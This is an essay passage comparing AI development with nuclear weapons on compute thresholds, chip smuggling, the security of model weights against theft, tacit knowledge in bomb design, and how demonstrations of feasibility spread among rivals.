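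Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips that a given capability requires. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four, even if the chips themselves did not improve. The plausible range for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, and a trend in older language models may not hold for every new skill. Still, inspectors would have to keep revising a threshold for chips, whereas the IAEA has used the same figure for plutonium, 8 kilograms, for decades.

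Demonstrations can contribute to this shift. Much of the American lead had come from access to computing power, but Arbel and Tokson argue that OpenAI's o1 moved the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could compete despite having fewer chips. Distillation weakens the controls further, because the follower benefits from computing that the leader has already paid for.

Smuggling and overseas rental create other gaps. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. That would exceed the number in the five-month example above, although chips scattered among many buyers are much less useful for one large training run. Unlike uranium, which has to be in the reactor, chips can also be rented in another country and used over the internet.

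The most serious objection may be that nearly everyone who buys AI chips has an ordinary reason to. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear technology is specialised and housed in visible buildings, while the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical. To verify a limit on military AI, inspectors would have to examine a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware.

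Both nuclear and AI equipment can serve peaceful and harmful purposes, but the problem is smaller for nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor. The IAEA can cope because reactors number in the hundreds and most civilian reactors do not need weapons-grade material. There are millions of AI chips, and those that run models to answer customers' questions can also run models to search for software flaws.

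Comparing chips to uranium is reasonable when a developer is producing a new frontier model, but poor once that model exists. The analogy also fits training better than other kinds of computing. Outsiders can see a data centre full of chips but not what its owner is computing.

### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a finished product, whereas someone who stole Los Alamos's documents in 1945 still had to build reactors. Security at AI companies is therefore more important than the nuclear comparison might suggest.

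In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways attackers could steal weights, including hacking, bribery and physical intrusion. They defined five levels of security, each intended to withstand a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped intelligence services. They concluded that no company could yet reliably resist the most capable states if those states made theft a priority, and that reaching that level of security would take years and help from governments.

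The RAND report's basic advice is to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people and programs access them, and prepare for dishonest insiders. It also recommends running models on hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while they are in use. Each measure costs money or slows research, so a developer in a close race has a reason to delay it.

A model's large size can make its weights harder to steal. Answers to customers are mostly short text, so a company can limit how quickly data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one million bits a second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to leave, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a company that serves millions of customers needs a much faster connection overall.

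Arbel and Tokson call AI models softer targets than nuclear secrets because private companies hold them in networked data centres instead of classified government sites. This overstates how well governments protected nuclear secrets. Klaus Fuchs worked on the Manhattan Project, one of the most secret projects in the world, and gave away its central design. There is better evidence for a difference in what a thief gains from a successful theft.

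### Knowledge that documents do not carry

Some scholars think nuclear weapons are also harder to copy than a focus on uranium suggests, because building them takes skill that nobody has written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) call this tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. As quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they contrast it with explicit knowledge, which is information that people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people mostly acquire it by practice or by working with someone who has it.

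The founders of Los Alamos underestimated how much work it would take to design an atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had not foreseen.

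Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* collects later examples. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed, partly because they had chosen unfamiliar designs and materials. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but still had to solve many problems again. At the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 fully experienced weapon designers, and a good astrophysicist needed around ten years to become one.

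Pakistan's experience suggests that building a bomb takes more than fissile material. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this did very little to speed up Pakistan's programme, whose engineers still had to learn how to build what the drawings showed. But the evidence is thin, because Pakistan did not test until 1998 and outsiders do not know exactly when it had a working weapon or how far politics held the programme back.

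Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in the 1960s in which Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The laboratory's experts judged that they had succeeded in under three years. They only needed a design on paper, so they never had to obtain plutonium or make anything from it.

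Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but it leads to more failures, higher costs and a longer wait. It therefore adds to the delay that scarce fissile material already causes.

AI developers also depend on tacit knowledge. Large training runs go wrong in ways that papers seldom explain, and Cottier found that a shortage of experienced engineers was one of the main obstacles to copying GPT-3. But people who download a finished model need very little of that experience, because the weights already contain the results of the developers' skill and ordinary software can run them. Dennis describes a similar change in biology, where copying DNA once required a technician with unusually skilled hands and now requires only learning to use a machine.

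MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, the skill would die out and the weapons would, in a qualified sense, become "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of how to make them. The skill of training a frontier model could be lost in the same way, but a model whose weights are on thousands of private drives would remain usable as long as people still have computers that can run it.

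### When feasibility is the only thing revealed

In both domains, a demonstration that reveals only that a feat is possible gives observers nothing to copy. A government does not get plutonium by hearing of a new bomb, just as a laboratory does not get the weights of an unreleased model by reading about it. The news can still change what people are willing to fund, and it most helps those who already have the scarce equipment and trained staff.

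AI and nuclear weapons differ in how many rivals are ready to copy a demonstrated capability. In August 1945 only the United States had a reactor producing plutonium. The Soviet Union had seized enough uranium in Germany to start its first two reactors, but had built neither. Knowing that a bomb was possible could prompt a crash programme in Moscow, but the Soviets still had to build the reactors and factories and find more uranium. A modern nuclear programme would face a similar wait, during which other governments might detect it and respond with sanctions, offers of protection or an attack.

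Several AI developers already own large data centres, which they built to serve customers and train their next models. They can switch these to a new problem within days. OpenAI could act on the Navier–Stokes rumour so quickly because it already had the model and the chips. A rival that has to develop a new training method may need months, and one without enough chips may need much longer. An outsider would see little change in any of these cases, since a data centre can look the same and use the same amount of electricity whatever the developer is working on.

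A small group without a large supply of chips can do almost nothing with the knowledge that an AI capability or a nuclear weapon is possible. If it later obtained stolen weights, it could use the demonstrated model as soon as it rented a server, but with stolen nuclear documents it would still need fissile material to build a bomb.
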